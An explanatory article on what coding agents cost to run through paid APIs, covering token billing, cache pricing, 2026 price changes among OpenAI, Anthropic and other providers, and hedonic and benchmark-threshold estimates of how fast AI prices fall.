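# Low-cost coding agents and the economics of API access

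## How agents are billed, and what "cheaper" can mean

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software. It reads and edits files, runs tests and tries again until it finishes the task or gives up. The models behind most coding agents run on servers owned by the companies that developed them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and pay for the amount of text the model takes in and produces. Both companies cut their prices in 2026, in one case by about 80%, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July.

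The price of an agent's work affects who can have software built without hiring programmers. Because customers rent the model, its provider can also cut off someone who uses it to build something dangerous, though this stops them only if they can't run an equally good model elsewhere. People use "cheaper" for several different quantities, and any change in who can have software built, or in providers' power to stop misuse, depends on which of these has fallen.

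### Tokens and the agent loop

Language models process text in tokens, which are usually short words or pieces of words. Anthropic's pricing documentation gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token. Companies split text differently, so a million tokens from one vendor may hold less text than a million from another. *Cost Per Task, Not Cost Per Token* (Solovey, 2026) gives figures of about 1.88 tokens per English word for Anthropic's recent Claude models and about 1.17 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Solovey runs DoiT, which sells cloud-cost management, and took several of the paper's figures from secondary trackers.

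A model by itself only produces text, and running it in a loop turns it into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for a fix to a failing test. A program on the user's machine, called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a note on the working directory and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a certain command or open a certain file. The harness carries out the tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

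The harness has to send the whole history because the model retains no memory between calls. OpenAI's API has an option that avoids some of this resending, but Codex does not use it. Bolin explains that not using the option keeps each request self-contained and lets OpenAI serve customers who do not allow it to store their data.

The number of billed tokens therefore grows faster than the number of steps. If every step of the loop adds k tokens to the prompt, step n starts with (n − 1) × k tokens of old text, and over N steps the model rereads k × N(N − 1)/2 tokens. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens of file contents and test results and 800 tokens of the model's own writing. Over 50 steps, the new text comes to 140,000 tokens and the reread text to 2,800 × 50 × 49/2, or 3.43 million. A session of 100 steps has twice as much new text but about four times as much reread text, or about 13.9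 million tokens.

The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in during one call, limits this growth. When a Codex session passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a much shorter version and continues from there.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens agents use in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They ran eight models, four times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and input tokens accounted for most of the difference.

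### What providers charge for

Providers quote prices in dollars per million tokens, with different rates for different types of tokens. Output is the most expensive because the model generates it one token at a time. Fresh input, meaning text the model has not yet processed in the session, costs a fifth as much as output on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-6 family. Cache reads cost the least, usually a tenth of the price of fresh input. After processing a prompt, the provider can store the intermediate results and reuse them when the next prompt begins with the same text.

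The match has to be exact from the first token onward. Bolin recounts a bug in which Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. When the cache works, the provider's computation grows roughly linearly with the length of the session rather than quadratically. The customer still pays for every re-read, so the cache-read part of the bill still grows quadratically, though at a lower price per token.

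Two further charges are easy to overlook. The first is for storing text in the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the fresh-input price for five minutes of storage and 2 times for an hour; OpenAI adopted the 1.25 multiplier with GPT-5.6, in an announcement that Willison (2026) quotes. The second is for thinking tokens, the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. Both companies bill these as output, whether or not the customer sees them. Users can usually set how much effort a model puts in, and OpenAI charges the same rate per token at every setting, so a higher setting costs more only because the model writes more.

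Each company also sells models in tiers, from small and fast to large and capable. In OpenAI's price table for the GPT-6 family, the flagship, Astra, costs $10 for fresh input and $50 for output. Sol costs $2 and $10, and Luna, the smallest, costs 10 cents and 50 cents. Astra therefore costs 100 times as much as Luna, and the ratio is the same for cache reads and cache writes.

Within a tier, the price also depends on the terms of use. Anthropic's documentation lists a 50% discount for work that can wait to be processed in a batch, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a faster mode at double the normal price. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens. An agent that added 2,800 tokens to its prompt at each step would exceed that length after 97 steps.

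### One session at several prices

A session much like the 50-step one might use 3.5 million tokens of cache reads, 100,000 tokens of fresh input and 40,000 tokens of output. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 as its most capable generally available model, cost $10 per million tokens for input, $50 for output and $1 for cache reads. Leaving out cache-write charges, the session would cost $3.50 for cache reads, $1.00 for fresh input and $2.00 for output, or $6.50 in all. Its September successor, Fable 5.1, kept the input and output prices but cut the cache-read price to $0.25, which lowers the total for the same session to about $3.88.

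| Model | Fresh input | Output | Cache read | Cost of the session | Cache reads as share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | $6.50 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 | $3.88 | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 | $3.10 | 23% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $1.30 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.065 | 54% |

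The session costs six and a half cents on GPT-6 Luna, assuming Luna takes the same steps and writes as much as Fable. A small model may well take longer on a hard task, or fail.

The blogger Max Woolf (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that cache reads make up 96% to 99% of token expenditure when agents write code, and concludes that the 75% cut in Fable's cache price makes the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use. In this session, cache reads are 96% of the tokens but only 54% of the Fable 5 bill, so the cut saves 40%. Woolf's range looks right for the share of tokens but too high for the share of spending.

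A longer session would not bring cache reads to 96% of the bill in this example. To reach that share, they would have to cost 24 times as much as everything else. Each step adds 6 cents' worth of new text (2 cents of input, 4 cents of output), so the agent would have to re-read $1.44 worth at each step. At Fable 5 prices, that is 1.44 million tokens, and Anthropic's recent models have a context window of one million. An agent that took very small steps over a very long history might reach 96%, but the available measurements are well below that.

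Anthropic estimates, according to TechSpot, that the new cache price lowers costs by about 25% for typical work and by up to 45% for heavily agentic work. Because the price of cache reads fell by three quarters, those figures imply that cache reads had made up about 33% of the total cost for typical work and up to 60% for heavily agentic work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, found that the cut lowered the cost per task on its Intelligence Index by about $1.40, from $5.16. That implies a share of roughly 36%, though the index includes question-and-answer tests with little to re-read, which lowers the figure. Bai and colleagues found that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest cost in every phase, from setup to closing summary. A share of about half would fit that result.

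Leaving out cache writes makes little difference to the estimated cost of a long session. If Anthropic charged all 100,000 fresh tokens at the five-minute write rate, the Fable bill would rise by 25 cents. In a short conversation, cached text is reused fewer times, so the savings offset less of the cost of storing it. One developer ran six-turn conversations through GPT-5.6 Luna and posted the results on OpenAI's forum as *GPT-5.6 Luna costs ~96% more than GPT-5.4 mini*. About 70% of the input counted as cache writes, which made up about nine tenths of the cost at the prices the developer used.

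### Four things that can get cheaper

The posted price is the public list price per million tokens. It is easy to look up and compare over time, and many customers use it to choose models. But it is only a rate, so a model with a higher price per token can cost less to run if it uses fewer tokens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared the list prices of eight models with what each cost to run on nine sets of problems. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of GPT-5.2 but cost 22% more to run.

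Thinking tokens account for most of the reversals. On one competition problem about lottery odds, which both models solved, GPT-5.2 wrote 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 11,749. When Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill without thinking tokens, 70% of the reversals disappeared. They added agents to the paper in a May 2026 revision, and the share of reversals rose to 32%. They attribute the reversals in that version partly to the number of steps, since one model could take ten times as many as another on the same task.

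The constant-capability price is the cost of reaching a fixed level of measured performance with whichever model does it most cheaply. The release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest flagship, shows how much this can differ from the posted price. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1, at its highest effort setting, cost $3.76 per task, 20% more than Fable 5 at $3.14. Its cache reads were cheaper, but it wrote about 1.7 times as much output. It also scored higher, 66 against 62. But Claude Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model released in July, scored 63 at $2.34 per task, so the price of matching Fable 5's score had fallen by a quarter.

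Cost per completed task is total spending on the model divided by the number of tasks it finished correctly. The total includes failed attempts, since the provider charges for them too. Solovey gives the simplest formula, which divides the cost of one attempt by its probability of success. At $1 per attempt and a 50% success rate, a solved task costs $2.

That formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last, which is doubtful. Bai and colleagues found 100 tasks out of 500 that all eight models failed, and a customer who kept retrying those might pay indefinitely. The models also tended to use more tokens on these tasks than on the ones they all solved. It is safer to divide the total spending on a batch of tasks by the number solved.

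A single run gives a poor estimate of this cost. In the same experiments, the most expensive of four runs on a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the extreme cases differed by a factor of 30. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a smaller typical spread, a factor of 1.34, when an agent repeats a task from an identical description.

The measure also leaves out people's time. Solovey describes a hypothetical airline support agent that costs 22 cents per attempt with one model and 30 cents with another. If each breach of company policy costs $25 to clean up, the first model comes to $2.63 per correct task and the second to $1.47, because the second causes fewer breaches. The result depends largely on the $25, which is a guess. Still, where mistakes are expensive, tokens may be the smaller part of the cost.

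The last quantity is the user's total bill, which is the cost per completed task multiplied by the number of tasks. It can go up while the other three go down. For example, a small firm might pay $10 per million tokens for a flagship model in January. An attempt at a typical task takes 400,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, so a completed task costs $8, and the firm completes 100 of them a month. By July, a better flagship costs $5 per million tokens. It uses 600,000 tokens per attempt but succeeds three times in four, so a completed task costs $4. A new small model can also match January's success rate at 40 cents per attempt, compared with $4 for the old flagship. The firm switches to the better flagship and starts giving it work that nobody had time for before.

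| | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price of the flagship, per million tokens | $10 | $5 | −50% |
| Cheapest attempt at a 50% success rate | $4.00 | $0.40 | −90% |
| Firm's cost per completed task | $8 | $4 | −50% |
| Tasks completed per month | 100 | 500 | +400% |
| Firm's monthly bill | $800 | $2,000 | +150% |

Woolf reproduces figures from Vercel, a hosting company whose gateway passes requests to many different models. By October 2026, the average cost of a token on the gateway had fallen to 43.3% of its April level, but total spending had risen.

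### Closed and open-weight models

Claude and the GPT-6 models are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the developer or a host the developer has licensed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. People who run a model on their own machine may not pay a price per token. They pay for electricity and hardware instead, and they have to pay for the hardware even when it is idle, so the cost per token depends on how busy the machine is.

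Many people who use open-weight models still pay a provider to run them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, launched its V4 Flash model in April 2026 at 14 cents for input, 28 cents for output and 0.28 cents for cache reads. At those prices, the 3.5-million-token session would cost about 3.5 cents. The warning about posted prices applies here too. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models of an earlier generation used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, which made some of them more expensive per question.

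Renting also gives the provider some control over the user. Every prompt and answer passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can check them for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Anthropic, for example, keeps the prompts and answers of its Fable models for 30 days by default to monitor them for safety, and redirects many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models.

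The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse certain requests before publishing it. After that, the developer cannot take copies back or see how people use them. A company that hosts the model can monitor its own customers, but they can switch to another host or run the model on their own machines.

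## Posted prices and price indices

Until late April 2026, OpenAI's flagship was GPT-5.4, which cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *API Pricing*. Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026) reported that its successor, GPT-5.5, arrived on April 23 at twice that price, the largest increase in the GPT-5 series. DeepSeek V4 Flash went on sale the same month at 28 cents per million output tokens, less than a hundredth of GPT-5.5's price. By the end of September, OpenAI was selling a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at a third of GPT-5.5's output price.

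The models behind these prices change with every release, so a price index is meant to separate changes in price from changes in quality. In a detailed index published in November 2026, quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The fall was 7% a year when the author tracked each model's own price.

### Price changes in 2026

The table lists the year's main price changes in dollars per million tokens. The last column shows what the earlier example, a 50-step coding session, would cost at each set of prices, again assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens.

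| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cache read | 50-step session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 23 | GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $0.25 | $1.73 |
| April 23 | GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 | $3.45 |
| April | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.0028 | $0.035 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 | $3.45 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 | $0.69 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 | $3.25 |
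| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | $0.14 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 | $2.60 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | $6.50 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | $1.90 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $1.30 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $0.95 |
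| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 | $3.10 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.40 | $3.80 |

The developers' price lists confirm most of the later rows. Anthropic's *Pricing* includes Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's list includes GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol come from Woolf's timeline, and those for GPT-6.2 Astra come from the programmer Simon Willison's running log of model prices, *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (Willison, 2026). *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) indirectly supports the price of GPT-5.5 by describing the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra, which launched at $2.50 and $15, as half the price of GPT-5.5.

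The steepest cut was to GPT-5.6 Luna, a model already on sale, whose price OpenAI lowered by 80% on July 30. OpenAI also lowered the price of Terra by 20% and left Sol, the largest of the three, unchanged. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credited more efficient serving. Three weeks later, OpenAI cut Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by a third. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) described this as a promotion lasting at least until November 21.

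Promotions make price histories harder to interpret. Anthropic's September rate card states that a promotional price is not a list price, yet in August the company had made Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon in the fall at $2 and $10, with notice that both prices would double on December 1. A series built from launch prices would show Google matching GPT-6 Sol but omit the announced increase.

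Other reductions came with new models. On September 22, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at 20% less than Opus 5 for input and output and 60% less for cache reads. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Woolf estimates that Opus 5.5 is 40% to 60% cheaper to use than Opus 5. The 50-step session costs 42% less at the new prices, and a customer would save 60% only if the whole bill came from cache reads. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol disappointing in use. OpenAI replaced it a week later with GPT-6.1 Sol, at the same input and output prices.

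Prices at the top of the range, by contrast, rose for most of the year. OpenAI's flagship cost $15 per million output tokens in early April, $30 after April 23, $50 from September and $40 from mid-November. A customer who always used the latest flagship therefore paid 2.7 times as much per output token after the November cut as in early April. If OpenAI's comparison is right, a customer content with GPT-5.5 could have switched to Terra in the summer and paid half as much.

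The cost of processing a given text can also rise while the list price stays the same. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at Sonnet 4.6's list price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, discounted to $2 and $10. But the new model splits text into more tokens. Willison ran the same documents through both models and counted about 42% more tokens for an English text, 27% more for a Python file and 1% more for a Chinese text. The one-third discount therefore saves about 5% on the English text and 15% on the Python file.

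Models with the same base prices can also differ in cost when prompts are long. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both cost 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output, but Haiku's prices are five times as high for prompts over 100,000 tokens, while Luna's rise only past 272,000. In the 50-step session, the prompt passes 100,000 tokens at about step 37. Haiku's higher prices apply to the remaining 14 steps, so the session costs roughly 16 cents with Haiku, compared with 6.5 cents with Luna.

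Providers sometimes charge less to customers who share their data. Willison notes that in August Meta sold its Muse Spark 1.2 model at $1.25 and $4.25, or at $0.10 and $0.20 to customers who let Meta use their data to improve its products.

### How an index holds quality constant

Economists have dealt with this problem for decades with computers, which kept improving while their prices stayed much the same. They have two main methods. A matched-model index follows the price of each product from one month to the next and averages the changes. It compares identical products, but a new product can't affect the index until its second month on sale, so the index misses any change in the price of a given quality that came with the product's arrival. A hedonic index uses regression to estimate how price depends on quality in each month, then compares the price of the same quality across months.

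Suppose two models are on sale in January and a third, better one arrives in February. Each has a capability score, and no model's price changes.

| Model | Capability | January price | February price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $4 | $4 |
| B | 2 | $8 | $8 |
| C | 3 | not on sale | $8 |

The matched-model index compares A with A and B with B, and shows no change. The average posted price goes up by 12%, from $5.66 to $6.35, because C is one of the more expensive models. (These are geometric means, the usual choice for price indices.)

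For the hedonic index, a statistician fits the equation

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

to all five prices. The coefficient β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model in the same month. Here, one extra point of capability goes with a price about 52% higher. The average capability of the models on sale rises by half a point between January and February, from 1.5 to 2, and half a point is worth about 23%. Since the average price rose by only 12%, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 9%.

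In January, each extra point of capability doubled the price, so a buyer who needed a capability of 3 might have paid $16 for a model like C, which costs $8 in February. The hedonic index falls by less than half because it covers the whole market, including the two models that did not get cheaper.

### Zhu's index for 2025 and 2026

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) applied both methods to models that process text and code. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, most of them from archived copies of pricing pages. The hedonic index also requires a measure of quality, for which Zhu used 4,605 benchmark scores covering 782 models. Zhu had both prices and benchmark scores for 500 models.

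No benchmark covers all of these models, and a benchmark that separated the models of 2023 may be too easy for those of 2026. Zhu therefore estimated a single capability number for each model from all its scores together, using a method from educational testing:

logit(score) = a × (θ − d) + error

In this equation, θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The logit function converts a percentage into a number with no upper or lower limit. For example, 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. Zhu set a to 1 and d to 0 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so a model with a θ of 1 should score about 73% on it.

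Zhu used ten "anchor" benchmarks to put old and new models on one scale. Each had scores for at least ten models from before July 2024 and at least ten from after, and the newer models' scores still varied. Zhu fitted the anchors first and then placed the other 54 benchmarks relative to them.

The regression uses a blended price of three parts input to one part output. Because the premium for capability might change over time, Zhu ran the regression in overlapping 13-month windows and joined the results into one series. The study gives annual rates in logarithms, where a fall of x means a proportional fall of 1 − e⁻ˣ.

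Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in logs). The hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59% (0.11 to 0.89 in logs). The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs. Their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the whole period, which was worth 0.58 a year in logs at the estimated premium. All of the quality-adjusted fall therefore came from better models arriving at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, as in the three-model example.

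Zhu cites Byrne and colleagues, who found the same pattern in microprocessors, where the official matched-model index understated the fall in prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of older chips. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses matched models without a hedonic adjustment for the software in its consumer price index.

Most of the fall happened in a few months, with February and September 2025 accounting for half of it. Zhu removed one model at a time and attributes 34% of the February drop to DeepSeek-R1 and 43% of the September drop to OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. Starting the series a month later, after the February drop, lowers the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

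The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Its movements add up to +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, which is wide enough to include a moderate fall. A pause in the decline is plausible because OpenAI doubled its flagship price in those months and Anthropic introduced Fable 5 at $10 and $50, although an index of several hundred listings depends on much more than two companies' flagships. Either way, the 40% rate describes 2025 better than the first half of 2026.

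Zhu originally planned to include August 2026, and the first version of the paper reported an annual fall of 0.73. But the August prices came from live web pages and the earlier ones from archives, and 286 of the 295 listings for July had no counterpart in August. Among the 203 models Zhu could identify in both months, the median price change was zero. Zhu concluded that the August drop came from the change of source and removed that month. Zhu chose the window after seeing the result, which is usually a reason for suspicion, but the choice made the headline finding smaller, and Zhu reports both figures.

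### How much depends on the benchmarks

Capability scores estimated from benchmarks contain errors, which affect the estimated premium for quality. Zhu tried three ways of handling them. The method chosen in advance draws 20 plausible values of each model's capability and averages the results. It gives the 0.51 rate and tends to understate the premium. Treating each score as exact gives 0.89, and regression calibration, a standard statistical correction, gives 0.75. Zhu doesn't know which is right for these data, so the uncertainty is larger than the interval around any one estimate.

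Contamination is a more serious problem. Benchmark questions and answers often circulate online, and a model that has trained on them will score better than its general ability warrants. If newer models have had more exposure to the anchor benchmarks, part of their apparent improvement isn't real, and the index overstates how fast the price of a given level of capability fell.

Zhu planned to test each anchor by comparing models from before and after its publication. This was impossible for seven of the ten, because nearly every model in the data was newer than the benchmark. Zhu also tested whether models of equal estimated capability, but from different years, scored differently on the same benchmark. They did on six of the nine anchors with enough data. Contamination would produce such differences, but models from different years also differ in other ways, so the test can't prove contamination.

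Zhu then estimated the capability scale again without those six anchors. The models' ranking hardly changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but the annual fall in the index shrank to between 0.34 and 0.38, or about 29% to 32%, depending on how errors were treated, and two of the three intervals now included zero.

The effect can be this large because a hedonic index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. If model C in the example had a capability of 2.2 instead of 3, it would still rank first, but the index would fall by 3% instead of 9%. In Zhu's data, the average improvement in capability stayed about the same without the six anchors, but the price premium for one standard deviation of capability roughly halved when Zhu treated the scores as exact. A high correlation between two rankings is therefore weak evidence that a price index using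 them is reliable, although people often cite such correlations to defend benchmarks.

In every version, the central estimate shows the hedonic index falling several times as fast as the matched-model index, so the direction of Zhu's result is more secure than the 40% figure.

### Price per completed task

Zhu also tried to measure the price of finished work by multiplying each model's posted price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests from Artificial Analysis. In the same kind of regression, one version of this index rose by 0.31 a year, another rose by 0.79 and a third fell by 0.48. All the intervals included zero, so the data do not establish that quality-adjusted prices per task fell.

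They don't establish that prices per task stayed level or rose, either. Artificial Analysis counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. About two thirds of the observations depend on this step. The data therefore omit any changes in a model's token use while it was on sale. The series also include only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI, a research group, identified as the cheapest ways to reach various levels of performance, so they can't be used to test Epoch's finding of a much faster decline.

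The first version of Zhu's paper reported a per-task result, which the second version withdrew. Replacing that result would require measuring token use month by month.

### Other estimates

In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a quality-adjusted indicator of AI prices. Its economists, André and colleagues, built it from the characteristics, prices and providers of models, and combined several types of AI, including some that Zhu left out. According to Zhu, the combined indicator fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or about 58% a year, which is close to the top of Zhu's range. The periods the two studies cover barely overlap, so both figures could be right if prices fell faster in the earlier period.

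*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, March 2026) uses 62 launch prices and other milestones since 2020. Du divided them into three tiers by input price and fitted a constant percentage decline to each. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier (below $0.50), every 1.55 years in the middle tier and every 3.59 years in the flagship tier (above $5).

| Estimate | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
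| Zhu, matched models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |
| Zhu, hedonic, all anchors | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% to 59% |
| Zhu, hedonic, six anchors excluded | January 2025 to July 2026 | 29% to 32% |
| OECD indicator | March 2023 to January 2025 | 58% |
| Du, economy tier | 2020 to 2026 | 47% |
| Du, middle tier | 2020 to 2026 | 36% |
| Du, flagship tier | 2020 to 2026 | 18% |

Du's percentages are much weaker evidence than Zhu's, although they look similar. Du's curves explain only 19% of the variation in the economy tier, 31% in the middle tier and 3% in the flagship tier. Du accepts that flagship prices did not decline steadily, and attributes this to the high prices of early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 at $15 per million input tokens. DeepSeek-R1 then appeared at 55 cents, in the same quarter as the first big drop in Zhu's index.

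Sorting models into tiers by price also distorts the price trend within each tier. Suppose a company replaces a 60-cent model with a 40-cent one. The old model was among the cheapest in the middle tier, and the new one is among the most expensive in the economy tier. The average price in both tiers can go up, even though the only change was a price cut. Du also applies the tiers inconsistently, naming GPT-4 as an example of a flagship but measuring the middle tier's price decline from GPT-4's $30 price.

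Du's paper also reports that token prices fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in 2020 to 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. Both prices are accurate and the newer model is far better, but the two models come from opposite ends of the price range. $60 was the price of the largest GPT-3 model, and OpenAI sold smaller ones for far less, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the cheapest of hundreds of models. This is partly why the implied decline, about 75% a year, is much faster than in any of Du's tiers. It doesn't measure how fast prices fell for a typical customer.

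Du also finds that the decline accelerated in May 2024, around the time DeepSeek entered the market with a 14-cent model. The timing is plausible, but Du chose the date by testing every candidate and keeping the one with the strongest result, which makes the reported p-value of 0.005 look more convincing than it is.

### Discounts, weights and the cuts since July

All these estimates rely largely on posted prices, and many customers pay less. Anthropic offers a batch discount and negotiates volume discounts with large customers. Willison reports that in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began giving subscribers on plans of $100 a month or more API credits equal to the price of their plan. If such discounts grew over the period Zhu studied, actual prices fell faster than the index, and if they shrank, actual prices fell more slowly. No public data exist on privately negotiated discounts.

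Cache reads matter more for coding agents. Zhu's blend of input and output prices omits them, so Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same index price, $20 per million tokens, despite the 40% saving on the 50-step session.

The index also gives every listing the same weight, regardless of how much people use it. Zhu checked the effect of this for 56 models in 2025, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many providers. The hedonic index for those models fell by 86% a year (1.94 in logarithms) without weights, and by 95% (3.07) when each model was weighted by the number of tokens it handled. The sample is small and, as the unweighted figure shows, unusual, but the result suggests that the main index may understate the fall in the prices of the models people use most.

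Equal weighting would also hide most of the effect of Luna's 80% cut. With 295 listings in July, an 80% cut to one listing lowers a matched-model index by only about half a percent, no matter how many customers Luna has.

The cut came a day before Zhu's window ended, and most of the year's other reductions came later. The promotion on GPT-5.6 Sol would show up in a matched-model index, if only slightly. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 were new models, so only a hedonic index could capture their lower prices. In 2025, the index fell because better models arrived at similar prices. Several of the fall 2026 releases were better and cheaper than their predecessors, so an index extended to November would probably show prices falling again.

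## The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score

A price index covers every model on sale, but a customer with a particular job needs only the cheapest model that does it well enough. Several studies use a benchmark score as the standard for "well enough" and measure how fast the price of the cheapest model that meets that standard has fallen. It has fallen much faster than the 40% a year in Zhu's index. Epoch AI published the most widely quoted estimate in September 2026, a 13-fold fall every year, or about 92%.

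### The threshold method

To apply the method, a researcher picks a benchmark score, finds the cheapest model that had reached it at each date, and fits an exponential curve to the prices. Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) did this for six benchmarks in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, an early Epoch AI study. They used the scores of well-known models as thresholds. For example, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions that also anchors Zhu's scale. Over the next 21 months, five more models in turn became the cheapest to score at least that high. Prices are per million tokens and combine input and output.

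| Release date | Cheapest model scoring 33% or more | Price | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The curve has the form

log(price) = a − b × years

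and the price falls by a factor of eᵇ each year. Here b is about 3.7, which gives a 40-fold fall. The curve smooths over a very uneven series, since Claude 3 Haiku cut the price twelvefold in a week and nothing much happened after May 2024. It also starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. The first and last prices alone imply a fall of about 27-fold a year.

Across all their thresholds, Cottier and colleagues found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The slowest fall was for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The fastest was for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and it is based on four models released within seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, from $7.50 to 12 cents, and the 900-fold figure extrapolates that pace to a full year. Cottier and colleagues cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and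 might not last.

A bigger weakness is that the study measured the price per token but not how many tokens a model needs. This mattered less in 2023, before thinking tokens became common. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* called the earlier estimate poor evidence, both for this reason and because its benchmarks were unusually open to contamination.

### From tokens to whole answers

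In *The Price of Progress*, revised in March 2026, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT calculated what it cost to run each model on a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, taken from archived pages from April 2024 to November 2025. Each price change counted as a new data point. GPQA Diamond has the most data points, with 138 prices for 93 models.

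They then fitted one equation per benchmark:

log(cost of the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. Unlike the threshold method, the regression assumes that costs fall at the same rate at every score.

The main results include only models that were good value when they were released. If one model scores 60% for $2 and a later one scores 55% for $3, the later model is excluded because it scores lower and costs more. Economists call the remaining set the Pareto frontier. The table gives the factor by which cost fell each year.

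| Benchmark | Good-value models | 90% interval | Data points | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 | 3.8 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 | 7.0 |
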